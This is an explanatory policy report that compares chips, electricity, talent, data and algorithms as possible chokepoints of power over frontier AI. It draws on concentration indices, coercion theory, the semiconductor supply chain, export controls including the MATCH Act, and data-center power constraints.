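# Which Input to Frontier AI Is the Chokepoint of Power: Chips, Energy, Talent, Data or Algorithms

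## How frontier AI is made, and what makes an input a chokepoint

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building and running them. That work requires five inputs: chips, electricity and sites for data centers, researchers, data, and algorithmic know-how, meaning the methods that turn the rest into a working model. Governments already treat some of these inputs as instruments of power. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and China licenses exports of several metals that chipmakers need. Such measures rest on the idea that a state or firm could control one input tightly enough to decide who has advanced AI and on what terms. Analysts disagree about which input that is, partly because they disagree about the facts of supply and partly because they use "chokepoint" to mean different things.

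### From a method to a running service

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that computers adjust until the network performs well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's lifecycle into development, which covers design, training and later enhancement, and deployment, when people use it. The paper lists three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute, the computing capacity that trains, tests and runs models. It adds people as a fourth input because they produce the other three and run the process. The paper counts electricity and sites as part of compute, but this report treats them separately because a company can own chips and still lack the power or a site to run them.

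Work on a model begins with design, when researchers choose its architecture (for instance, how many layers the network has and how they connect), data and training procedure. Talent and know-how matter most visibly at this stage. The inventors of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, contributed a new idea. Sastry and colleagues note that they had about as much data and compute as others before them.

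Meanwhile, other staff gather data: text, code and images, mostly from the internet. They throw out what is useless or duplicated and buy what they cannot collect. People make some data to order by labeling examples or grading a model's answers, and models now generate a good deal more.

Before training a large model, researchers train many small ones to compare methods and estimate how each would perform at full size. These experiments use the same kind of chips as the large model. A laboratory short of compute therefore tests fewer ideas and builds know-how more slowly.

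The next step is the main training run, in which thousands of AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, train a single model for weeks or months. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, then the software compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct one more likely. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A run of this size needs a building, fast connections between the chips and a steady supply of power.

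The model then goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, and a person or a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The data at this stage consists of tasks and ways of grading them. Every attempt requires running the model, so this stage also uses a lot of chip time.

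Finally, the company serves the model to users by running many copies at once, which takes chips and electricity for as long as people use it. Serving matters to the argument about power because a thief can copy a model's weights in an afternoon but still needs the hardware to put a million copies to work on a problem.

Money is not among the five inputs because it buys them. A company with a large budget can outbid poorer rivals for researchers, chips, power contracts and data. But money doesn't help when an input isn't for sale, either because no factory has made the chip yet or because an export control (a law that forbids or licenses sales to foreign buyers) keeps a machine out of the country. Money strongly affects who can compete at all, but an input is a chokepoint when even a buyer with enough money can't get it, and counting money as a sixth input would hide that.

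### Scarcity, concentration and control

This debate tends to confuse three properties of an input: scarcity, concentration and controllability. An input is scarce when a shortage of it limits output now. Economists call such an input the binding constraint, because adding more of the other inputs helps little until its supply grows. An input is concentrated when few actors hold the supply. It is controllable to the extent that a holder can see who uses it, keep chosen users away from it and meter how much the others take.

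Sastry and colleagues call these abilities detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and they find all three in compute. Outsiders can find a large training cluster because it fills a data center and uses a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to ship chips, and regulators can count chips and operations. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because anyone with a copy can make another, while the original holder keeps its own. The paper, which aims to show policymakers a way to govern AI, argues that compute is easier to control than the other technical inputs. That does not mean a government could control it well against a determined rival, and the paper lists diversion, evasion and better algorithms among the limits.

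An input can have one of these properties without the others. Electricity for new data centers is scarce in the United States, where a new generator typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain. But no firm or state controls the world's electricity supply, and Akimitsu gives the power layer no concentration score. China produces about 99 percent of the raw supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, though the ores that contain it are common. A published training method may be more valuable to a developer than electricity or gallium, but nobody can withhold it.

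A chokepoint is an input that developers need and cannot easily replace, controlled by so few that a holder can deny it to others. It is often different from the binding constraint, the input that currently limits output. A chokepoint may limit nobody's output for years, until its holder decides to withhold it. The binding constraint can move from chips to power and back as suppliers expand, without changing who could cut off whom. A defense ministry therefore has more reason to worry about the chokepoint, while a company planning next year's data centers worries about the constraint.

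"Power" can also mean either denial, the ability to stop others from having AI, or command, the ability to have it oneself and direct its use. A state that controls a single necessary input can deny AI to others, but command requires all five inputs, or dependable suppliers of whatever the state lacks. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest chip patterns. By stopping ASML's sales, the Dutch government could, in principle, slow every maker of advanced chips, but that would bring it no closer to a frontier model of its own. Another country might have enough of every input to build excellent models but no way to stop others from doing the same.

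### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. One squares each supplier's percentage share of the market and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Market concentration can be measured by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal suppliers scores 100. Three firms supply high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI accelerator, with shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent. The squares of these shares add up to 4,174, the figure Akimitsu reports. Dividing 10,000 by this number gives about 2.4, which is how many equal-sized firms would produce the same score. American merger authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

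The index depends on who counts as one holder. Of the three memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American. Counted by country, the index is roughly 6,600, and it would be 10,000 if South Korea and the United States acted together. The gap can be wider still for organizations that produce frontier models. Akimitsu puts their index at around 490 in 2025, but above 5,500 in 2026 when they are grouped by nationality (a provisional figure, from part of a year). For questions about denying access to an input, the country or alliance is generally the right unit, because governments forbid exports.

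An HHI also leaves out substitutes. Industrial economists have long objected that concentration proves little about power unless buyers cannot switch to something outside the market. Akimitsu argues that each step in making an AI system meets this condition because a producer cannot skip it. This is hard to dispute today for lithography, which has one maker, but the argument is weaker over ten years because a determined buyer may build a replacement in that time.

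### The theory of leverage

Albert Hirschman, the economist who gave the index half its name, devised it to study political dependence between countries. His book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) grew out of the economic pressure that Germany put on its neighbors before the Second World War. Countries that both gain from trade may not lose equally when it stops. A large state can steer commerce so that an interruption would hurt its partners much more than itself, then use the threat of interruption to win political favors. Hirschman called this the "influence effect".

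Leverage in this sense comes from asymmetry, which *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) tries to measure. It derives a coercer's expected leverage from its share of the target's imports, giving more weight to sectors where buyers find it hard to switch. The paper estimates that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest (Harvard Gazette, *When global trade is about more than money*, 2025). But an average across sectors can mislead when the question is about chokepoints, because a country with modest leverage overall may still control the one machine that an industry cannot do without.

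Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, moved the analysis from pairs of countries to networks. Businesses looking for efficiency tend to route their dealings through a few hubs, and once the hubs exist, it is hard for any one user to leave. A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

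A state with the hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the firms that run the hub. Farrell and Newman compare two networks in which the United States was central. In financial messaging, Washington and its allies could both collect information and cut countries off from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. In internet communications, Washington could collect information but had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to exclude another state. They also exclude from their account ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers and no hub. Advanced chips fit the account well because they depend on a few factories and toolmakers. The hub is much harder to identify for training methods, which spread through papers, conversation and people who change jobs.

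Economists have since put these ideas into equations. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, define power as the ability to induce a government or firm to do something it would otherwise not do. The target gives in only if giving in costs less than losing the input. The loss from a cutoff is therefore the ceiling on what the holder can demand. For a small economy that spends a share Ω of its budget on the threatened inputs, they derive

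loss = β × [1/(σ − 1)] × log[1/(1 − Ω)]

Here β stands for returns to scale, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far more of one input can make up for less of another. The result is in logarithms. If β is 0.8 and a tenth of spending is at stake, the economy loses about 2 percent of its output when σ is 5 and about 57 percent when σ is 1.1. When σ is 1 or below, production in the paper's model stops entirely if any one input is missing. The paper applies this to ASML, arguing that withholding its machines from China is a powerful threat only as long as China can neither buy nor build close substitutes.

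Their later work adds that power rises very steeply as a holder nears full control. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, a holder that supplies a share ω of what a country buys abroad withdraws its goods, and the effective price of that basket of imports goes up by a factor of

[1/(1 − ω)]^(1/(σ − 1))

With σ at 2, a holder of half the supply can double the price. A holder of 85 percent can multiply it by almost 7, and a holder of 95 percent by 20. Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, reaches a similar rule from the record of sanctions: a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, and leading the market is not enough. Clayton and colleagues conclude that another provider with only a tenth of the market lets a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. A supplier with a tenth of the world's accelerators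 might equip the data centers of a mid-sized country, but China or the United States would need far more. The estimates assume that firms have had time to rearrange their purchases, so the damage in the first months would be worse.

The holder of a chokepoint does not have to rely on that input alone. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* that a dominant state's strength comes from joint threats, such as blocking semiconductors and access to the dollar system together. A government with incomplete control of chips can therefore make up some of the difference with other threats. But countries that expect coercion subsidize their own alternatives beforehand, even inefficient ones, and in the model of fragmentation a dominant state can preserve its influence by committing to restraint. A state that carries out its threat also loses bargaining leverage,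 because it has already withheld the input.

### Why a very cheap input can stop production

In the formula for a cutoff, the loss grows with the share of spending at stake, but Akimitsu explains why an input with a tiny share may still do harm. Let θ be an input's share of a product's cost, that is, its price times the quantity used, divided by the total cost. A 1 percent rise in the input's price then raises the product's cost by θ percent.

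Suppose a metal accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a chip. If its price rises tenfold and the manufacturer uses as much as before, the chip costs only 0.9 percent more to make. But if the metal is unobtainable and nothing can replace it, the manufacturer can't make the chip at all. Akimitsu places gallium and the other minerals in AI hardware among the inputs whose main risk is being unavailable rather than expensive.

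Substitution reconciles the two arguments. In Clayton and colleagues' formula, the loss is close to zero when Ω is small and σ is well above 1, but it grows without limit as σ falls toward 1, however small Ω is. A tiny cost share alone therefore neither protects the buyer nor signals danger. It even gives the buyer a defense, since a manufacturer can afford to stockpile years' worth of such a cheap input or pay an alternative refiner many times the old price. Any shortage then lasts only from when the stockpile runs out until the replacement arrives.

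### How far other inputs can make up for missing compute

A developer that loses access to one maker's chips has two ways out. It can find other chips, or it can get by with fewer chips and better methods, data and people. A calculation shows how much depends on the latter. Let C be compute and A everything else that goes into frontier AI, with both equal to 1 at the start, and let output be

Y = [0.5C^r + 0.5A^r]^(1/r)

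The elasticity of substitution between C and A is 1/(1 − r). Suppose an embargo cuts compute by 90 percent, to 0.1, and leaves A unchanged. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and output falls to 1/(0.5 × 10 + 0.5), or 18 percent of its former level. If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5 and output falls to (0.5 × 0.316 + 0.5)², or 43 percent. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes √(C × A) and output falls to 32 percent.

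| Elasticity | Output after losing 90% of compute | Output with no compute | A needed to restore output after the 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0% | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 32% | 0% | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 43% | 25% | 2.8 times as much |

The cases differ more in the last column than in the first. With an elasticity of 0.5, a developer could have unlimited talent, data and know-how and never get above 20 percent of its old output. With an elasticity of 2, it could recover all of its old output by somewhat less than tripling them. The dispute over chokepoints is largely about this elasticity. People who think chips are the chokepoint are in effect claiming that it is well below 1, and people who expect ingenuity to make up for missing chips are claiming that it is higher.

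The field grows so fast that even these large gaps amount to a delay. Akimitsu cites an estimate that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era. If output grew at the same pace, a developer at 18 percent of the leader's level would be about fifteen months behind, and one at 43 percent about seven.

The equal weights of 0.5 are only a convenience, and a single A combines inputs that may interact with compute quite differently. Researchers, for example, need chips to test their ideas. The elasticity also depends on how long a laboratory has to adjust. In the first month after losing its chips, a laboratory can do little except run fewer experiments. Within three years, it can redesign its models around the hardware it has, and its government can pay for new factories.

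## The view that chips and chipmaking machines are the chokepoint

The view that chips are the chokepoint combines two claims: developers cannot do without large amounts of compute, and compute is the input that a government can most easily withhold. Many American analysts and legislators look to hardware when they ask how a state could control AI, mainly because a few firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the equipment for chip factories. Even a government that pays for new factories still has to equip them. These analysts and legislators accept that frontier AI needs other inputs too. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that talent, data and energy matter, "but chips are the foundation."

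### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues support the first claim with the history of the field. Modern AI took off between about 2010 and 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors, chips originally built to draw images. Since then, the general performance of language models has improved predictably as developers have applied more compute. For the second claim, they cite the three properties of detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and add a fourth, the concentration of the supply chain. Data and algorithms do worse than compute on all four.

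A large training cluster is hard to hide, but a valuable dataset fits on a shelf of disks, and a researcher can memorize a training method.

The inputs differ even more in excludability. Owners can keep data, algorithms and trained models secret, but a single leak may end that secrecy permanently, whereas smuggling a crate of chips past customs gives the smuggler only the chips in that crate.

Compute also comes in units. A regulator who knows how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they ran can estimate the size of a training run:

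operations = chips × operations per second × seconds × share of capacity in use

Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 100 days at 40 percent of capacity, carry out about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Data has no comparable measure, because a model may learn more from a million well-checked mathematics problems than from a billion pages of advertising. Researchers can measure a better algorithm only indirectly, usually by how much compute it saves.

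The fourth property is that AI chips come from a complex supply chain in which a few actors dominate chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication. Sastry and colleagues also call the chain highly inelastic, meaning output responds little when demand and prices rise. By contrast, data comes from millions of sources, and new methods come from laboratories and universities in many countries.

These properties would allow finer control than a ban on sales. The paper discusses an international registry of AI chips, reports from cloud companies about large training runs, limits on how many chips a buyer can connect, and hardware that a regulator could restrict remotely. Some of these ideas are in trials and others need fundamental research, and the paper's authors disagree about which would be desirable. The argument so far is comparative, and compute could be much easier to control than data but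 still hard to deny to a large, rich country. How hard depends on who could refuse to supply what.

### From a design to a data center

Engineers design an AI accelerator by describing its circuits in code. Specialized software then turns the code into the positions of billions of transistors, checks that signals arrive on time and produces the patterns for manufacturing. Three firms sell 74 percent of this software, according to Akimitsu, whose market-share figures this account uses throughout. The two largest, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, so the US government could cut off a customer's access to their software. The customer's factories could keep making chips from existing designs, but its engineers would struggle to produce new ones.

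Chip manufacturing starts with polished disks of silicon called wafers. Five firms supply 90 percent of them, and Japanese companies lead the market. A plant that can't get new wafers has to stop production once it has used up its stock.

A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. Other machines etch away or deposit material following the pattern, and the factory repeats the cycle dozens of times to build the chip in layers. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, a technique called immersion. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest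 bump would be less than a millimeter high, according to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). An EUV machine is as big as a bus, has more than 100,000 parts and costs about $250 million.

The Dutch government can stop the export of EUV machines because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Germany also has a say because, as CNAS points out, the German company Zeiss dominates the precision optics. A buyer that was refused machines could keep running its existing production lines but would be unable to add new ones of the same kind. A chipmaker without EUV has to print the finest layers in several passes on immersion DUV machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

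Etching, deposition and inspection each need their own machines. Five firms sell 70 percent of all chipmaking equipment. Three of them are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), and the others are ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The American and Japanese governments could therefore keep a new factory from opening even if it had all the lithography machines it needed.

Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators but owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Taiwan accounts for 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication, the making of the most advanced chips that compute rather than store data. A refusal to make chips would take effect within months, since a wafer spends about that long in the plant. Either a refusal or a blockade of the island would hurt American developers as much as anyone.

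A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory chips and connecting them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. All three producers are based in South Korea or the United States, and without their memory, finished processors would sit unused.

Advanced packaging then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a densely wired base. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does about 90 percent of this work, so it could refuse customers at two steps.

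Finally, server makers put the accelerators on boards, and a data center operator connects thousands of them. Many AI developers rent this hardware from cloud companies, the three largest of which hold 63 percent of the cloud market. A refusal to supply takes effect fastest at this stage, because a cloud company can end a customer's access within a day, while a ban on lithography machines may take years to affect the number of chips.

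### What the concentration figures measure

Akimitsu scores these markets on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, with figures as of July 2026. The last column gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce each score.

| Market | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
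| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

Concentration rises from the models people use toward the machines that make the chips, which favors the hardware view. But the figures vary in quality. The one for model usage comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and Akimitsu treats it as a proxy. The cloud figure uses revenue in place of installed computing capacity. The shares for memory and packaging are market researchers' estimates for 2025. Taiwan's 92 percent comes from a 2021 report, and TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona.

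Two important steps have no score because only the leading share is known. Squaring that share gives a minimum score, which is how packaging gets its 8,100. This method gives AI accelerators at least 7,400, since one firm has 86 percent, and leading-edge fabrication at least 8,460 when counted by country. Chipmaking equipment as a whole could score below 1,800, with five firms holding 70 percent, even though it includes EUV lithography, which is a complete monopoly. A factory cannot replace a lithography machine with an etching machine, so the index for all equipment is a poor measure of who could stop production.

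A more serious problem is that Akimitsu's index mixes firms and countries on one scale. It counts ASML as one holder, but for minerals it counts the whole of China as one. If the top of the table is counted by country, the cloud index is at least 3,969, because the three big cloud companies are all American. The index for model usage is about 5,445, because Chinese models handled about 66 percent of the OpenRouter traffic and American ones 33 percent. EUV lithography is then less than twice as concentrated as model usage, while the table shows a gap of almost nine to one.

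The hardware view still holds after this correction because of who controls each input. The use of models is split between two rivals, and neither can stop the other from using its own models. By contrast, the leading firms at the most concentrated steps in making accelerators are American or based in countries that rely on the United States for their defense.

### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 data centers bought so much memory that makers of phones and computers ran short. Memory prices rose, and so did the prices of the devices.

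This is good evidence that memory supply is inelastic. If memory makers could have expanded quickly, higher demand would have brought more memory at roughly the old price. But HBM and ordinary memory compete for the same factories, and a new factory takes years to build. Phone makers had money but could not buy as much memory as they wanted at a price their customers would pay.

The evidence for control is weaker. AI companies outbid the phone makers for memory, which the richest buyers can still get, and nobody withheld it as a matter of policy. The shortage does suggest that a developer would be exposed to a deliberate refusal. With only three producers and supply already tight, a customer cut off by one of them would have trouble getting enough from the other two. High prices also make it more profitable for newcomers to enter, including ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese producer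 that American legislators want to cut off from foreign equipment.

### How a government turns concentration into control

The United States makes neither EUV machines nor most of the world's advanced chips, so a law that covered only exports from American soil would miss the most concentrated steps in chipmaking. The foreign direct product rule fills much of this gap. According to CNAS, it lets Washington claim jurisdiction over a product made anywhere if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. A chip designed with American software and made in a Taiwanese factory with American etching machines can therefore need an American license before it goes to a Chinese buyer. In 2020 the Commerce Department applied such a rule to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips, and TSMC stopped filling Huawei's orders.

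The rule gives Washington a veto over an entire product even if only a small share of it is American. Companies have a strong reason to comply, because a chipmaker that defied Washington could lose the American machines, parts and software it needs to serve all its other customers.

Even so, American governments have usually preferred that allies impose controls under their own laws. Dutch officials license Dutch exports and can supervise ASML far better than an agency in Washington can. Allied licensing can also block substitutes. If the United States alone bans the sale of an etching machine, a Chinese factory can buy a similar one from Tokyo Electron, and only the American supplier loses. CNAS dates this cooperation to 2018, when the first Trump administration began working with the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China. It led to an agreement among the United States, the Netherlands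 and Japan in 2023.

CNAS argues that chipmaking machines deserve more attention than chips. Chips fail or become obsolete within a few years, so even successful smuggling gives China only a temporary supply. Controls on machines have a much longer effect on what Chinese factories can make. But current controls still let allied firms sell Chinese companies some older lithography machines that can produce AI chips. Fedasiuk and Torres blame such older equipment for China's progress in narrowing the hardware gap.

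### Servicing and spare parts

A ban on selling foreign chipmaking machines to a country freezes the number it has, while a ban on servicing them could reduce that number. Lithography machines need regular calibration, new parts and software updates, and ASML still provides these in China. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that Chinese companies rely on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking.

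The effect of a servicing ban depends on how fast machines fail without the manufacturer's help. If 5 percent of the working machines failed each year, 265 of the 343 would still be working after five years. If 25 percent failed each year, 81 would still be working. CNAS cites an expert assessment that China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running, but gives no failure rate. Chinese engineers could slow the decline by stripping some machines for parts and making simpler components themselves.

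Opponents of tighter controls warn that they will push China to build its own machines faster. CNAS replies that the present arrangement already helps China do this, because Chinese engineers learn from foreign sales and service. Chiu similarly argues that continued servicing by American and allied firms speeds up the development of China's new immersion machines, which are not ready for production. A ban would remove this source of learning but also give Chinese factories a strong reason to accept inferior domestic machines, and neither argument settles how the two effects compare.

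Support for a ban extends beyond CNAS. *The Lithography Loophole*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute, recommends restricting ASML's servicing of immersion machines already in Chinese plants. It also recommends that governments deny all lithography exports to China by default and judge each machine by what it can produce, regardless of the buyer's declared use. Chiu believes existing American export rules already provide a way to restrict servicing, though many legislators want a new law.

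### The MATCH Act

That proposed law is the U.S. Congress's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The Senate text, introduced in April by two Republicans and two Democrats, would give the executive branch 60 days to list the machines and factories it covers. By day 150, the Commerce Department would have to restrict American equipment, and officials would have to certify whether each allied supplier country had adopted equivalent controls. If an ally had not, and diplomatic efforts had ended, Commerce would have to extend American jurisdiction to that country's machines. Officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

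The bill defines a chokepoint as a machine that no "country of concern", a category that includes China, can make in large enough numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Large enough means 75 percent of current demand from all such countries. Quality is comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be indifferent between the two machines or would prefer the one from the country of concern. The bill also covers immersion DUV machines and tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory, whether or not they meet this definition.

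This volume test is easy to pass, since a machine could qualify even if China already met 74 percent of its needs with equally good machines of its own. In the theory of leverage set out earlier, power rises steeply only near full control. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, withdrawing a quarter of the supply raises the effective price by only a third. The West has a much stronger position in immersion lithography, but for other tools the law could provoke allies and China over machines that gave little leverage.

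Under the bill, the government would refuse licenses to sell or service the listed machines almost anywhere in China, except at existing foreign-owned plants. "Servicing" includes repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. The government would also refuse licenses to supply nearly anything to certain companies. CNAS names these as Huawei, CXMT, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory producer YMTC, and the bill adds Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. The ban on supplying these companies would cover any item that can fall under American export rules, including foreign products with even a trace of American content, and therefore most spare parts.

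As of December 5, 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on April 22, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July, legislators moved to include the act and two other export-control measures in the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress may hold a final vote before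 the end-of-year recess, and the text in the defense bill may differ from the one introduced in April.

### Several vetoes in several countries

The most serious difficulty for the hardware view is that no single government controls the whole supply chain. The view's own evidence shows that many steps are concentrated, but in different places: design software in the United States, lithography in the Netherlands, fabrication and packaging in Taiwan, and most HBM in South Korea. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), legal scholars who compare American, Chinese and European strategies, stress that ASML gives Europe great leverage of its own.

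Dividing control of chipmaking among several holders makes it easier to block a rival but harder to secure one's own supply. A country that wants to make frontier accelerators needs every step, so the holder of any indispensable step can stop it. If a step has more than one capable supplier, all of them have to refuse. ASML's refusal is enough to block access to EUV machines, but for immersion machines Japan's Nikon would have to refuse as well. A state that wants a secure supply for itself has to keep every holder willing. By that standard, the United States depends on Taiwan almost as much as China depends on the goodwill of Washington's allies.

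Those allies are now objecting. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on November 26 that the MATCH Act goes "way too far" and that his government would ask Washington not to enforce it. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). A week later the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it aims to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own appeal (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*).

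Part of the resistance is financial. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's net sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives these figures and quotes the European Union's trade commissioner as insisting that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. Another objection is about fairness. CNAS acknowledges that Washington wants allied companies to give up Chinese revenue while American firms can still sell some advanced AI chips to China.

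Defenders of the hardware view answer that the United States has usually brought its allies along. The Dutch government criticized American restrictions in 2023, yet it introduced its own controls on ASML's advanced machines that year and, as Stan notes, has tightened them several times since. CNAS expects allies to follow again. It calls the diplomatic damage "real but justified" and argues that growing demand for AI chips elsewhere will make up for much of the lost revenue. Congress may also soon address the complaint about fairness. Another measure in the defense package would stop American companies from selling chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, though its effect on sales of the older H200, which Washington now allows case by case, is less clear.

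The record partly supports this answer. The Dutch made their earlier concessions one at a time, in negotiations whose outcome they could shape. The MATCH Act would set a deadline and a penalty, and would also cover servicing of machines ASML has already sold. If the Dutch still refused, the bill would let Washington restrict ASML's use of essential American components. ASML cannot quickly replace these components, so the threat is credible in the near term. But the threat would also give ASML and its Japanese competitors a reason to design their next machines without American parts.

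## The view that electricity and sites are the chokepoint

In much of the West, AI chips now arrive before the power to run them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that power was the company's biggest problem and that it could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in," according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. In August 2026 Microsoft still lacked enough powered space to meet demand for its cloud services, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the United States seek dominance in electricity supply in order to lead in AI.

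This view can hold even if the world has enough electricity overall. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School says in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* that the shortage is of "reliable, firm capacity at the right place and the right time." Firm capacity is power a customer can count on at any hour. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) makes the same point about the United States, which has the electricity but struggles to deliver it to the sites.

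Electricity demand is nevertheless growing quickly. Data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that they will use nearly 12 percent by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). One large campus can draw a gigawatt, the output of a typical nuclear plant.

### What a delay costs

Time to power is the delay between choosing a site and having electricity for it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study *The Compute Coalition*, built a financial model to compare this delay with other factors that attract or repel data centers. The model estimates the lifetime value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt site with Nvidia Blackwell servers in ten countries other than China: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, Australia, India, South Korea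 and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

For each country, the model combines construction, equipment and operating costs with taxes, the time until the site starts operating, twelve years of revenue, and what the business would be worth afterward. It averages the case where the site waits for a grid connection with the case where it starts on its own gas turbines. The result for the American site is roughly $10 billion. The researchers then changed one assumption at a time.

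| Change to the American site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |

At full capacity the site would earn nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay would cost much less than a year's revenue, because the site would still earn most of that income later.

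The country rankings closely follow construction speed. A typical project takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The United States ranks second, but an extra year would drop it to fifth, and saving nine months would put it first. The rankings leave out the war in Iran. If the war is prolonged, the UAE would fall from first to sixth.

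Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is proprietary. They also measure time only from the point when a developer has its main permits and a confirmed source of power, so their country estimates leave out the stage at which officials and neighbors can most easily stop a project. In their model, delay lowers the site's value by only about 5.5 percent, whereas 5 percent more revenue would raise it by about 8.5 percent. For a frontier developer, the greater harm from delay is probably falling behind competitors that can train their next models sooner. A model of a single 100-megawatt site, which is too small for frontier training today, can't capture that well.

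### What holds up a site

A developer first needs land and permission to build. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that local opposition now threatens even projects that large technology companies support. Skilled workers and equipment are also scarce. Goldman Sachs expects 40 to 50 percent of planned data center capacity to open late or never.

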